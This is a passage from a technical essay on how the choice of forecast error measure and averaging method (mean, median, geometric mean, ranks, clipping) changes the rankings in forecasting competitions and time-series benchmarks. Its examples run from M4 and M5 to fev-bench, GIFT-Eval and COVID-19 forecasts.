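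Armstrong and Collopy replied that there would be little reason to do such research if nobody could generalise from it. They cited their later work, in which conclusions about forecasting methods from the M-competition data were very similar on four other datasets. That is evidence about the methods, but they had not repeated their study of error measures on other data. They offered to cooperate with anyone who wanted to repeat it.

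Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy, who had worked on evaluating weather forecasts, thought the search for a single best measure was "doomed to failure". All the common measures reduce a forecast and an outcome to the difference between them. Winkler and Murphy wanted to start instead from the joint distribution of forecasts and outcomes, which can also show, for example, whether a method's high forecasts tend to be too high.

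Armstrong and Collopy answered from their experience developing rules for combining forecasts. They had made about 500 runs over three years and examined several thousand summary statistics, and they doubted that more detail would have improved their decisions. They also warned that people with many measures to choose from may pick the ones that support what they already believe. They noted that in the debate after the M-competition, the original researchers had used different error measures to defend their positions. They recommended choosing and justifying the measure before seeing the results. Dennis Ahlburg had examined 17 papers on population forecasting and found that none justified its choice of error measure.

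Winkler and Murphy were describing how to understand a method, whereas Armstrong and Collopy needed to make thousands of choices quickly, so their positions may be closer than they sound. A benchmark has to serve both purposes, but a single number is much better suited to making quick choices.

Ahlburg and Fildes disagreed with Armstrong and Collopy about the value of agreement between error measures. Fildes argued that a disagreement between two otherwise sound measures provides information about the data, and that researchers should report it instead of discarding one of the measures. By that reasoning, they should report the rank reversals in the Monash archive as results.

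In 1993 the econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry proposed a generalised version of squared error whose rankings do not depend on the scale of the series. Armstrong and Fildes (1995) replied in *On the Selection of Error Measures for Comparisons Among Forecasting Methods* that judging a measure by this property ignores other important criteria, and that earlier studies on real data had already shown squared error to be a poor basis for comparison.

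### Who won M4?

By the time of the M4 competition, with 100,000 series and 61 methods, the organisers had stopped using squared error. They ranked the methods by the overall weighted average (OWA), which combines sMAPE and MASE. Both are divided by the score of Naive 2, a naive forecast adjusted for seasons:

$$\text{OWA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{mean sMAPE}}{\text{mean sMAPE of Naive 2}} + \frac{\text{mean MASE}}{\text{mean MASE of Naive 2}}\right)$$

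The organisers described the OWA as "more indicative and robust than typical relative measures" because they divided only once, after averaging over all the series. This prevents a ratio from becoming huge when Naive 2 has almost no error on one series, but it doesn't limit the effect of series on which the method's own error is very large, because each average is still an arithmetic mean.

Egrioglu and Fildes (2020), in *A Note on the Robustness of Performance of Methods and Rankings*, pointed out that the distributions of both errors are heavily skewed, and recalculated the scores of the ten leading entries with medians. The table lists the entries in their official order. The last column shows how often each one had the lowest sMAPE of the ten:

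| M4 entry (first author) | Median sMAPE | Median MASE | OWA from medians | Best of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Smyl | 6.265 | 0.933 | 0.805 | 18.5% |
| 2. Montero-Manso | 6.259 | 0.932 | 0.804 | 11.0% |
| 3. Pawlikowski | 6.361 | 0.927 | 0.808 | 8.7% |
| 4. Jaganathan | 6.356 | 0.940 | 0.814 | 7.4% |
| 5. Fiorucci | 6.303 | 0.948 | 0.814 | 6.8% |
| 6. Petropoulos | 6.355 | 0.949 | 0.817 | 6.9% |
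| 7. Shaub | 6.490 | 0.979 | 0.839 | 7.4% |
| 8. Legaki | 6.547 | 1.005 | 0.854 | 8.6% |
| 9. Doornik | 6.670 | 0.975 | 0.849 | 10.4% |
| 10. Pedregal | 6.536 | 0.983 | 0.844 | 14.2% |

Smyl's entry, a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network, loses first place on all three median scores. Montero-Manso's team overtakes it on the OWA by 0.1%, and the top six entries in the official ranking also take the top six places on every median score. Their median OWAs differ by less than 2%, so a small change in any of them can alter the order. Egrioglu and Fildes concluded that the rankings changed dramatically, but these results support a milder conclusion.

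Egrioglu and Fildes also calculated rank correlations between the means and medians of sMAPE. These were 0.75 for monthly series, 0.44 for weekly and 0.53 for hourly. They called all three insignificant and inferred that the rankings had completely changed. But for ten methods, a correlation above about 0.65 is significant at the usual 5% level, so the monthly correlation is significant. Even an insignificant correlation wouldn't prove that the rankings were unrelated, because ten methods are too few to detect a moderate relationship. For MASE, every correlation was at least 0.84.

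Limiting the comparison to the top ten makes the rankings look less stable than they would across all 61 methods, because the top ten's scores are close together. It also leaves out any method that would enter the top ten if ranked by median sMAPE. There are probably some, since two of the competition's benchmark methods, ETS and an average of three kinds of exponential smoothing, have lower median sMAPEs than Doornik's team.

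A small group of series can also decide a close ranking by medians, even though no single series can have much effect. Pawlikowski's team has the lowest overall median MASE, 0.927, against 0.932 for Montero-Manso's. Yet Montero-Manso's team has the lower median on yearly, quarterly, monthly and hourly series, which make up 95% of the total. Pawlikowski's team leads only on weekly and daily series, with a particularly large advantage on the daily ones (1.65 against 2.39). The overall median depends on how many series have a MASE below about 0.93, and many more of the daily series seem to fall below that value for Pawlikowski's team.

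Ranking entries by how often each comes first on a series gives another order. Pedregal's team, tenth by the official score, is second with 14.2% of first places. A likely reason is that many of the other entries combine similar statistical methods. Their forecasts would resemble each other, so they would split the first places on series that suit them, which an unusual method would not have to do. Smyl's entry still ranks first, and it also predicts correctly most often whether a series will rise or fall. Smyl's M4 win seems fairly secure, even if Montero-Manso's team was marginally better on the typical series.

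### Larger reversals among the hourly series

*Evaluating State of the Art, Forecasting Ensembles- and Meta-learning Strategies*, by Cawood and van Zyl, provides a second set of M4 medians. It uses the original forecasts of five M4 methods, including Smyl's, and tests six ways of combining them. Its tables give the mean and median OWA of all 11 methods for each frequency. The rank correlations between mean and median OWA, calculated from these tables, are 0.97 for monthly and yearly series, 0.92 for hourly, 0.90 for quarterly and about 0.8 for weekly and daily. These are much higher than most of the correlations for the top ten methods by sMAPE. Several of the 11 methods are far apart in accuracy, which makes the mean and median rankings more likely to agree.

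Even so, some reversals are large. Four of the methods on the 414 hourly series show this best:

| M4 Hourly | Mean OWA | Median OWA |
|---|---|---|
| Smyl's hybrid | 0.440 | 0.370 |
| ARIMA | 0.577 | 0.332 |
| Plain average of the five methods | 0.847 | 0.738 |
| Neural network that combines the five | 1.427 | 0.685 |

Smyl's mean error is 24% lower than ARIMA's, but its median is 11% higher. ARIMA is apparently more accurate on a typical hourly series but fails badly on a minority. The contrast is even clearer for the neural network, which has a lower median error than the plain average but a mean above 1, making it worse than Naive 2 overall. Cawood and van Zyl attribute the network's failure partly to the small number of hourly series and partly to the long horizon of 48 steps. The mean is useful to anyone who must forecast all 414 series because it reflects large errors that the median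 leaves out.

The two sets of M4 medians are not comparable. For Smyl's monthly forecasts, Egrioglu and Fildes report a median OWA of 0.851, while Cawood and van Zyl report 0.637, about a quarter lower for the same forecasts. Egrioglu and Fildes divided the median errors by Naive 2's median errors. Cawood and van Zyl apparently calculated an OWA for each series before taking the median, and may have divided by Naive 2's mean errors, which are larger than its median errors.

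### Why the choice of measure sometimes hardly matters

Despite these disputes, Koutsandreas and colleagues (2021), in *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures*, found only small discrepancies between measures in a large empirical study. The ranking of methods mostly did not change significantly from one measure to another, especially between measures of the same kind, such as two percentage errors or two scaled errors.

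But they based the comparison on average ranks, so an enormous error can do no more than put a method last on that series. Some of the agreement is also automatic, because on a single series MAE, MASE and relative MAE divide the same errors by a constant shared by every method and so must rank the methods identically. Percentage errors and RMSE can give a different order, but only because they weight the time steps within the series differently.

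Their finding is therefore consistent with the near-perfect correlation that Armstrong and Collopy found between relative errors with and without squaring. The choice of formula for a single series seems to matter much less than how the errors are combined across series, so a study of average ranks can't show whether a leaderboard based on mean RMSE would keep the same order if it used medians.

### Other years and other series

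These reanalyses all rescore the same forecasts, so they can show that a ranking depends on the measure or on which series the organisers happened to include, but not whether it would hold in another year. In the M-competition each series had a single forecast origin. One recession in the hold-out period could affect hundreds of economic series at once, and splitting them into subsamples wouldn't reveal this because the recession would affect every subsample.

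Fildes tested the old worry about relying on one forecast origin by forecasting the telephone data from several. In a response to the commentators, Fildes reported that the worry had proved "all too correct" for those series, and expected the same of the M-competition, although nobody had done the analysis. A later study by Fildes, Makridakis and two colleagues again recommended using multiple origins, according to the summary in *Commentaries on "Generalizing about univariate forecasting methods"* (1998).

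A reanalysis cannot show whether a competition's results apply to other data. Fildes (2020), in *Learning from Forecasting Competitions*, compared M4's daily business series with 2,000 daily series from a retail dataset. On short-term forecasts, ETS had an sMAPE of 1.7% on the M4 series and 11.1% on the retail series. It beat a seasonal naive forecast by about 15% on the M4 series and about 27% on the retail series. The ranking of the methods changed less than their errors did, and ARIMA was more accurate than ETS and Theta on both datasets. Fildes, by then a self-described "competition sceptic", advised organisations to use M4 to shortlist methods and then hold a competition on their own series.

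## How current benchmarks limit the influence of outlier series

M4 had one large collection of series, but current benchmarks combine many. They mainly compare foundation models, which are neural networks that learn from a huge collection of series and then forecast new ones without further training. *fev-bench* has 100 tasks and Salesforce's GIFT-Eval has 97, where a task consists of a dataset, a forecast horizon and an error measure. These benchmarks usually scale the errors on each series and then average relative errors or ranks across tasks. Both steps reduce the influence of outliers, but neither removes it.

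### Scaling fails when a series hardly varies

MASE divides a forecast's average absolute error by the naive forecast's average absolute error on the series' past values. If those values hardly varied, the divisor is close to zero, and a small error produces a very large score.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, came across such a series by accident. They tested 13 methods on seven groups of series, one of which held 47 hourly series from the Danish electricity grid. One series recorded hydroelectric generation in an area with practically none, and was zero throughout except for a single reading of 0.000001. The methods received at most 2,016 hours of history. Over that period the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from 24 hours earlier, would have missed only twice: when the tiny reading appeared, and again a day later. Its average miss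 was therefore

$$Q = \frac{2 \times 10^{-6}}{2016 - 24} \approx 10^{-9}$$

Two neural networks forecast small positive amounts instead of zero for the hydro series. Their average errors were about 0.4 and 0.06 in the units of the data, but dividing by $10^{-9}$ gave MASEs of 400 million and 60 million. Averaged over all 47 series, this one series adds about 8.5 million and 1.3 million to the two networks' mean MASEs. Without it, the mean MASEs of all 13 methods lie between 1.0 and 1.5.

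The study's main comparison ranks the methods on each series and averages the ranks. Its conclusion for the Danish group was the same with and without the hydro series. With 13 methods, one series out of 47 can change a method's average rank by at most 12/47, or about a quarter of a place.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi then excluded every series with fewer than three distinct values in its history. They note that a relative threshold would have missed this series. Its divisor is tiny but twice its average value, so the series looks volatile in relative terms. Their own rule would also have missed it if the history had contained a second tiny reading of a different size, because the series would then have had three distinct values.

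Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) screen the data in their benchmark, TIME, before scoring. They flag a series for human review if its five most common values make up most of the observations, a rule that would have caught the Danish series. They also treat a value as extreme if it is more than nine interquartile ranges (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles) from the local median, and replace it with the preceding valid value. For bell-shaped data, nine interquartile ranges is about 12 standard deviations, so most genuine spikes survive. But if more than three quarters of the nearby values are zero, the interquartile range is zero, and the rule as stated would erase any nonzero value, such as the sales of a product that rarely sells.

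### Short histories give noisy divisors

MASE's divisor can also be unreliable for a series that varies normally. With 24 monthly observations, the divisor is an average of only 12 year-on-year changes. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, generated 7,200 series from nine known processes, so they could see how much the divisor varies between series of the same kind.

For one seasonal process, the divisor's standard deviation fell from 33% of its mean with 24 observations to 9% with 200. For another process, it stayed between 34% and 44% of the mean at every series length, presumably because its trend drifts, so some series change much more from year to year than others.

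This noise raises the average MASE, because halving the divisor doubles the score while doubling the divisor only halves it. If the divisor is lognormal and independent of the forecast error, the average rises by a factor of $1 + c^2$, where $c$ is the divisor's standard deviation as a fraction of its mean. The increase is 11% for the short histories and less than 1% for the long ones, so a dataset of short series can look harder to forecast than it is. The noise doesn't affect the ratio of two methods' errors on the same series, because the divisor cancels.

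### Why benchmarks use the geometric mean for ratios

*fev-bench* divides each model's error on a task by the error of the seasonal naive forecast, then takes the geometric mean of these ratios across tasks. It subtracts this mean from 1 to get a "skill score", so a score of 0.3 means the model's errors are on average 30% below the baseline's.

If a method's error is twice the baseline's on one series and half the baseline's on another, the error ratios have a geometric mean of 1 but an arithmetic mean of 1.25. Swapping the method and the baseline also gives an arithmetic mean of 1.25, so each looks 25% worse than the other.

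With an arithmetic mean, the choice of baseline can even decide which of two other methods wins:

| Errors | Method A | Method B | Baseline X | Baseline Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Task 2 | 30 | 12 | 40 | 10 |

| Average relative error | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, baseline X | 0.875 | 1.150 |
| Arithmetic mean, baseline Y | 1.625 | 0.850 |
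| Geometric mean, baseline X | 0.866 | 0.775 |
| Geometric mean, baseline Y | 0.866 | 0.775 |

To prove that the geometric mean always avoids this, let $E_{rj}$ be the error of method $j$ on task $r$, $E_{rb}$ the baseline's error and $R$ the number of tasks. Then

$$G_j = \left(\prod_{r=1}^{R} \frac{E_{rj}}{E_{rb}}\right)^{1/R} = \frac{\left(\prod_r E_{rj}\right)^{1/R}}{\left(\prod_r E_{rb}\right)^{1/R}}$$

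The baseline appears only in the denominator, which is the same for every method, so another baseline would multiply all the scores by the same number and leave their order unchanged. (In the example, the scores themselves stay the same because X and Y both have a geometric mean error of 20.) Philip Fleming and John Wallace made this argument in 1986 about comparing computer speeds, and *fev-bench* cites them for it.

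A benchmark doesn't need a baseline to rank methods by geometric mean. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports the geometric mean of MASE.

### The case against averaging MASE arithmetically

The proof applies only to the step from tasks to the overall score. Within each task, *fev-bench* takes the arithmetic mean of MASE over the series. Andrey Davydenko and Robert Fildes objected to this kind of averaging in a 2013 study of how managers adjust demand forecasts. MASE divides a forecast's error by the naive forecast's past error. Its arithmetic mean is therefore biased in favor of the naive forecast, and series where that past error is small can dominate the mean.

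The example above also applies to series within one task. If its two rows are series and X and Y are two possible divisors, A ranks first by mean MASE with X, and B ranks first with Y. For instance, researchers can divide the errors on weekly data by the change since the previous week or since the same week a year earlier. Moghadasi and Ghaderi chose the previous week, following M4.

Davydenko and Fildes proposed dividing each method's MAE by a baseline's MAE over the same hold-out period and taking the geometric mean over the series. This makes the ranking independent of the baseline within a dataset too. It would not have solved the Danish problem, though, because the seasonal naive forecast for the hydro series presumably had zero error, which would have made the ratio infinite.

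### Ratios near zero, and clipping

The geometric mean is sensitive to ratios near zero. If a method has a relative error of $\rho$ on one of $R$ tasks, that task multiplies the method's overall score by $\rho^{1/R}$. With 100 tasks, a relative error of one in a million on a single task lowers the overall score by 13%, as much as reducing the error on every task by 13%.

*fev-bench* therefore clips relative errors to between 0.01 and 100. Compared with a tie, one of its 100 tasks can then lower a score by at most 4.5% or raise it by at most 4.7%. If the Danish group were one of these tasks, the worse of the two neural networks would have a relative error of about 6 million on it. Without clipping, that error would raise the network's overall score by 17%. Clipping limits the increase to 4.7%, which is still a lot for one meaningless series.

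Armstrong and Collopy (1992) limited ratios to between 0.01 and 10, so an extreme success can lower a method's geometric mean more than an extreme failure can raise it. A method with a ratio of 0.01 on one series and 100 on another gets a geometric mean of 1 with the *fev-bench* limits. With the 1992 limits it gets 0.32, which makes it look far better than the baseline.

Clipping also means that the choice of baseline can affect the ranking of methods, as *fev-bench* acknowledges. Suppose method A has errors of 0.001 and 1 relative to the naive forecast on two tasks, and method B has 0.01 and 0.5. Without clipping, A wins with a geometric mean of 0.03 against 0.07. Clipping raises A's 0.001 to 0.01 and its mean to 0.10, so B wins. If the baseline were ten times as accurate on the first task, the relative errors there would be 0.01 for A and 0.1 for B. Clipping would then change neither, and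 A would win again.

Some influential ratios also fall inside the limits. On the sunspot series that lowered ARIMA_PLUS's geometric mean by about 10%, ARIMA_PLUS had an error 0.0135 times that of each of three older methods. Clipping would not change this ratio if one of those methods were the baseline.

### What ranks and win rates leave out

*fev-bench* also reports a win rate, the probability that a model beats another randomly chosen model on a randomly chosen task, with a tie counting as half a win. This contains the same information as an average rank. With $M$ models,

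$$\text{win rate} = \frac{M - \text{average rank}}{M - 1}$$

so an average rank of 2.86 among ten models is a win rate of 79%. Neither measure takes any account of how large the errors are.

Xue, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show in *QUITOBENCH* how much rankings can differ when the size of errors counts. They tested ten models on 1,290 series of traffic to the applications of Alipay, a Chinese payment company, with 18 combinations of settings such as history length and horizon. They divided the series into eight groups by the strength of their trend and seasonality and by how regular they looked. CrossFormer, a neural network that they trained on similar data, had the best average rank by MSE in all eight groups but the lowest mean MSE in only three.

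The hardest group has strong trends, weak seasonality and little regularity. These are the five models with the lowest mean MSE on it:

| Model | Mean MSE, hardest group | Average rank by MSE, hardest group | Mean MSE, all eight groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-2.5 | 565.1 | 5.06 | 73.0 |
| TiRex | 569.9 | 5.99 | 73.6 |
| CrossFormer | 586.5 | 2.29 | 75.4 |
| Chronos-2 | 596.7 | 5.23 | 77.1 |
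| PatchTST | 603.7 | 3.22 | 77.6 |

The last column is the unweighted average of the eight published group means. The hardest group accounts for 97% of CrossFormer's total, so it determines the order of the models. TiRex has the second-lowest mean MSE there but only the seventh-best average rank. Within the group, a few errors must be very large, because the square root of CrossFormer's MSE is about 24, which is 40 times its mean absolute error of 0.600.

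Xue and colleagues infer from the ranks that CrossFormer has fewer catastrophic failures, and recommend it to people who worry about the worst case. An average rank can't support that conclusion because it doesn't reflect how bad each failure is. The mean MSE is weak evidence for the opposite, since TimesFM-2.5 leads by only 4% and that lead probably depends on a handful of series.

Ranks also depend on which methods are included. Suppose A beats B on three of five series, which gives average ranks of 1.4 and 1.6. Two new methods are then added, and they finish behind both A and B on the three series that A wins, and between B and A on the other two. A's average rank becomes 2.2 and B's remains 1.6, so B now leads although neither method has changed. This can easily happen when a benchmark includes several versions of one model, which tend to do well on the same series. Moghadasi and Ghaderi,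 for example, tested three versions of Chronos and two of TimesFM. Pairwise win rates, which *fev-bench* also reports, do not depend on which other models are included.

### How certain a lead is

Many researchers add Nemenyi intervals to average ranks to show which differences could be chance. With $M$ methods and $N$ series, two average ranks differ significantly if the gap is larger than

$$q\sqrt{\frac{M(M+1)}{6N}}$$

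where $q$ depends on the number of methods and is about 3.31 for 13 methods at the 5% level. For the 46 Danish series left after the exclusion, the gap has to be at least 2.7 places. Theta ranks first with 5.04, and ten of the other 12 methods are within 2.7 places of it. Moghadasi and Ghaderi count only six as tied with Theta, but its lead is not significant by either count.

The formula understates the uncertainty because it treats the series as independent, while the Danish series all come from one national grid and cover the same 48 hours. On 29 exchange rates, the 13 methods, including the seasonal naive forecast, did not differ significantly in an overall test. A foundation model had the best average rank there, but Moghadasi and Ghaderi sensibly did not count this as a win.

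With enough results, even trivial differences become statistically significant. Xue and colleagues found a difference between CrossFormer and Chronos-2 that would arise by chance with a probability of about $10^{-66}$. But the average difference in MAE was only 0.067 standard deviations, which they call negligible. They also treated results from different settings on the same 1,290 series as independent evidence, which exaggerates the certainty.

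*fev-bench* uses a bootstrap instead. It draws 100 tasks at random from its 100, allowing repeats, and recalculates the comparison between two models. It does this 1,000 times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Each draw compares both models on the same tasks, so differences in task difficulty largely cancel. Without ties, a model has to win about 61 of the 100 tasks for the whole range of win rates to lie above 50%. On the smaller, 20-task version, it has to win 15.

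The bootstrap can show whether a skill score depends on one task, because about 37% of the draws leave any given task out. It can't show whether the score depends on an outlier series within a task, since every draw includes either the whole task or none of it. The bootstrap also assumes that tasks are independent. *fev-bench* mostly avoids using a dataset more than once, whereas GIFT-Eval gets its 97 tasks from 55 datasets, partly by repeating them with different horizons. For benchmarks that reuse datasets this way, it would be safer to resample whole datasets or groups of related ones.

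### Where the arithmetic mean survives

The next table includes *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), which modifies series from GIFT-Eval and *fev-bench* to strengthen particular patterns, such as a trend or a link between two series.

| Benchmark | Within a task | Across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| *fev-bench* | Arithmetic mean of MASE | Clipped geometric mean relative to seasonal naive; win rates |
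| GIFT-Eval | Arithmetic mean of MASE | Geometric mean relative to seasonal naive; average rank |
| Xue and colleagues | Rank by MAE on each series | Arithmetic mean of the ranks |
| Zhang and colleagues | Arithmetic mean of MASE | Arithmetic mean |

TIME groups its results differently. Qiao and colleagues record scores for each forecast window and can combine series with similar patterns from different datasets, so a reader can see, for example, how a model does on strongly seasonal series.

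In *fev-bench* and GIFT-Eval, an outlier series can still decide the result of its own task, but the geometric mean and the ranks limit how much that task affects the overall score. This works well when outliers are isolated, but not when a model fails on a few series in many tasks, because those failures raise the mean error in each of those tasks. *fev-bench* also averages over up to 20 forecast origins per task, so one unusual period is less likely to decide the result.

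GIFT-Eval scores probabilistic forecasts with the weighted quantile loss, which sums the errors of all series in a task before scaling them, so series with the largest values count most. To avoid this, fev-bench scales each series separately, as MASE does.

### Do the different rankings agree?

Xue and colleagues report a correlation of 0.733 between rankings by MAE and by MSE, and conclude that their findings do not depend on the metric. They ranked the models on each series under both measures and then averaged the ranks, so the comparison measures the effect of squaring errors within a series but not the effect of averaging errors across series.

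Most of the agreement between the MAE and MSE rankings comes from the best model and the three worst, which hold the same positions in both. For the six models in between, the correlation is −0.26. The three foundation models rank second, third and fifth by MAE, but fifth, sixth and seventh by MSE.

The published results also allow the opposite test, which keeps MAE and changes only the averaging. Ordering the models by mean MAE instead of average MAE rank moves Chronos-2 from second place to fifth. The correlation between the two orders is 0.72, so the averaging matters about as much as squaring does. The order by mean MAE matches the order by average MSE rank, except that the last two models swap places. Giving large errors extra weight, within a series or across series, puts the foundation models at a disadvantage here.

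The mean error and the average rank probably differ because of the settings with short histories, rather than because of a few outlier series. With only 96 past values, the foundation models have an average MAE of 0.455, compared with 0.343 for the neural networks trained on the benchmark's data. With 576 or more, the foundation models do better. Errors are larger when histories are short, so those settings have more weight in the mean, while the average rank counts all settings equally.

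Zhang and colleagues found closer agreement when they compared rankings by arithmetic mean MASE with rankings by the geometric mean of MAE relative to the seasonal naive forecast. Kendall's correlation (the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders) averaged between 0.88 and 0.92 on the four sets of tasks, and between 0.87 and 0.91 when they used RMSE in place of MAE. At a correlation of 0.9, the two rankings order 5% of the pairs differently.

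This test changes both the error measure and the averaging, so it can't show which of them causes the remaining disagreement. Four of the ten models are simple baselines, such as repeating the last value. They nearly always lose to the foundation models, which raises the correlation. In the published scores for GIFT-Eval's short-horizon tasks, the average correlation is 0.89 for all ten models but 0.75 for the six foundation models alone.

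The agreement can also be much worse on a particular test. These are the results on the 20 tasks of the smaller *fev-bench*, after Zhang and colleagues strengthened the influence of one series on another:

| Model | Arithmetic mean of MASE | Geometric mean of relative MAE |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM 3.0 | 1.302 | 0.503 |
| Moirai 2 | 1.344 | 0.606 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 1.409 | 0.589 |
| Toto 2.0 | 1.507 | 0.572 |
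| Chronos-2 | 1.659 | 0.562 |
| Timer-3.5 | 1.954 | 0.572 |

TimesFM 3.0 is first in both columns, but the order of the next four models is reversed. Moirai 2 is second by the arithmetic mean and last by the geometric mean. A few tasks with very large scaled errors probably dominate the arithmetic means, and Moirai 2 seems to do relatively well on those tasks. The seasonal naive forecast has a mean MASE of 4.1 on this test, compared with about 1.2 on the equivalent GIFT-Eval tests.

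Neither study replaced the arithmetic mean within a task with the median. Doing so would require the error on every series. In the Monash archive, mean and median MASE rank different methods first on 8 of the 20 datasets, mostly by small margins. If current benchmarks are similar, using the median would change the winner of many tasks, but it would affect the overall ranking only if the changes tended to favour the same models.

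## Choosing and reporting a summary according to what the forecasts are for

Scaling, ranking and clipping all reduce the influence of the largest errors, but a company that loses money from forecast errors loses it from the large ones too. If every unit of error costs the company the same amount, its total loss is that amount times the sum of the errors, which can be calculated from the mean and the number of series but not from the median. The method with the lowest mean error is therefore the cheapest, even if its whole advantage comes from one series.

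### Errors in units and errors in money

Converting errors to money can change which series dominates the total. The shop in the earlier example had mean absolute errors of 4 candles, 8 kettles and 800 batteries. Suppose each unit of error costs it $5 for candles, $30 for kettles and $0.20 for batteries. The errors then cost $20, $240 and $160. Kettles account for 57% of the total cost but only 1% of the error in units.

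Armstrong and Collopy recommended relative errors for comparing methods, but conceded that these have little to do with the economic benefit of a forecast. Reducing an error from 40 to 20 is the same relative improvement as reducing it from 10 to 5, but may save four times as much money. Of six measures, they rated only RMSE "good" for its relationship to decisions, although it was also the least reliable. They thought RMSE might still suit forecasts of floods, power shortages or a weak company's cash flow, where a few large errors cause most of the damage, as long as the series have similar scales.

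Stephen Taylor objected to excluding outliers because sudden price changes are real. In the commentaries on Armstrong and Collopy, Taylor wrote that a serious claim about forecasts in finance usually comes with an evaluation of their consequences for people in the market. With several series, this often means testing a portfolio based partly on the forecasts. A portfolio's profit is the sum of the gains and losses on its assets, so a crash in one asset counts in full.

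The M5 competition combined scaled errors with weights based on money. As Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2022), in *M5 accuracy competition*, report, it covered 42,840 series of unit sales at the retailer Walmart. Its measure for each series, the root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE), is a version of MASE with squared errors:

$$\text{RMSSE}_i = \sqrt{\frac{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} e_{i,h}^2}{\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}(y_{i,t}-y_{i,t-1})^2}}$$

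The organisers weighted each series' error by its recent sales in dollars and added up the weighted errors. The series belong to 12 levels of aggregation, from one product in one store up to total sales, and each level has the same total weight. The single series for total sales therefore counts as much as all 30,490 product-store series combined.

The M5 measure gives more weight to products that bring in more revenue, but it divides each product's errors by the typical daily change in its sales, so it does not measure errors in dollars. Suppose two products each sell $10,000 a day, but sales of the first typically change by $100 a day and sales of the second by $5,000. A method with an RMSSE of 1 on both gets the same penalty for each, although its errors on the second product are 50 times as large in dollars.

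Other competitions have set weights by hand. Hewamalage and colleagues describe an earlier Walmart competition that gave holiday weeks five times the weight of ordinary weeks, and a grocery competition that gave perishable goods a weight of 1.25 and everything else 1. Such weights are arbitrary, but anyone can see and dispute them, whereas the weights in an average of raw errors depend on the units used to record the data.

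Even a good estimate of dollar errors may not predict how much a company saves. Hewamalage and colleagues cite a study of the M5 data by Spiliotis and colleagues, in which simple methods could outperform sophisticated machine learning when judged by the resulting inventory decisions. When the consequences of those decisions are this easy to simulate, the simulated cost is a better basis for choosing a method than any error measure.

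### Cases or growth rates in an epidemic

Epidemic forecasters face the same choice. In *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) studied forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in 32 European locations, submitted by seven models between March 2021 and December 2022. The usual score for these forecasts, which extends the absolute error to probabilistic forecasts, depends heavily on the number of cases. In their regression for forecasts two weeks ahead, the score grows roughly as the predicted number to the power of 0.88, so a place with 100 times as many cases adds about 57 times as much to the average.

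They proposed taking logarithms of the forecasts and the data before scoring. If cases grow exponentially from $y_0$ at an average rate $r$, and the forecast implies a rate $\hat r$, then after $t$ weeks the error on the log scale is

$$\left|\ln\left(y_0 e^{\hat r t}\right) - \ln\left(y_0 e^{rt}\right)\right| = t\,|\hat r - r|$$

The starting number of cases cancels out, leaving only the error in the growth rate. For small errors, the result is close to a percentage error, but unlike sMAPE it has no upper limit.

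Suppose a model predicts that a small town will stay at 20 cases a week, and the number rises to 200. It also predicts 10,000 cases for a large city that has 9,000. Measured in cases, the city's error is more than five times the town's (1,000 against 180). On the log scale, after adding 1 to every number as Bosse and colleagues did to handle zeros, the town's error is much larger (2.26 against 0.11). A hospital manager who needs beds may care more about the city's error of 1,000 cases, while an official watching for new outbreaks needs a model that predicts the rise in the town.

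Switching from the original scale to the log scale hardly changed the models' rankings on any single forecast, but it changed them considerably once Bosse and colleagues averaged scores over places and dates. The model that combined all the others ranked first on both scales. Models were penalized most on the original scale for predicting further growth after cases had peaked, while missing the start of a new wave was penalized more heavily on the log scale.

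The argument for scoring forecasts on the original scale is that they matter most where the most people are ill. Bosse and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend using the log scale in addition to the usual scores. They also found that the constant added before taking logarithms implicitly weights the places. A constant of 0.001 instead of 1 gave the smallest places the most influence on the average, while a very large constant restored the weights of the original scale. They recommend plotting the average score for each place to see how a given constant affects the results.

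Error averaged over weeks may also miss what health officials want to know. In *A Framework for Evaluating Epidemic Forecasts*, Tabataba, Chakraborty and colleagues (2017) evaluated six forecasting methods on the 2013–14 US influenza season, using features such as the week and height of the peak. No method was best on every feature, and even on a single feature the ranking depended on the error measure.

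### Which forecast does each measure favour?

Forecasters who know which error measure will be used can adapt their forecasts to it, because forecasting the mean of the possible future values gives the lowest squared error on average, while forecasting their median gives the lowest absolute error.

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* shows how much this matters with a simulation of a volatile asset whose value averages about 1. On most days the value is well below average, and on a few it is far above. A "statistician" knows the true probabilities and forecasts the mean for each day. An "optimist" always forecasts 5 and a "pessimist" always 0.05. These are their average errors over 100,000 days:

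| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Error ÷ actual value | Error ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Best possible forecast for each measure | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Despite having complete knowledge of the asset, the statistician has a larger absolute error than the pessimist and a larger error divided by forecast than the optimist. The last row shows the errors when a forecaster with the same knowledge may choose a different number for each measure. The best choice for absolute error is the median, which is 0.455 times the mean here. For error divided by the actual value, the best choice is practically zero.

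Gneiting concluded that whoever asks for a forecast should either announce the error measure in advance or ask for a specific quantity, such as the mean, and score the forecast with a measure suited to that quantity. Kolassa applied this argument to the M4 competition in *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure* (2020). M4 averaged sMAPE and MASE, which are generally minimised by different forecasts, but each entrant could submit only one forecast. Hewamalage and colleagues summarise Kolassa's view as being that an evaluation with several measures needs a separate forecast for each.

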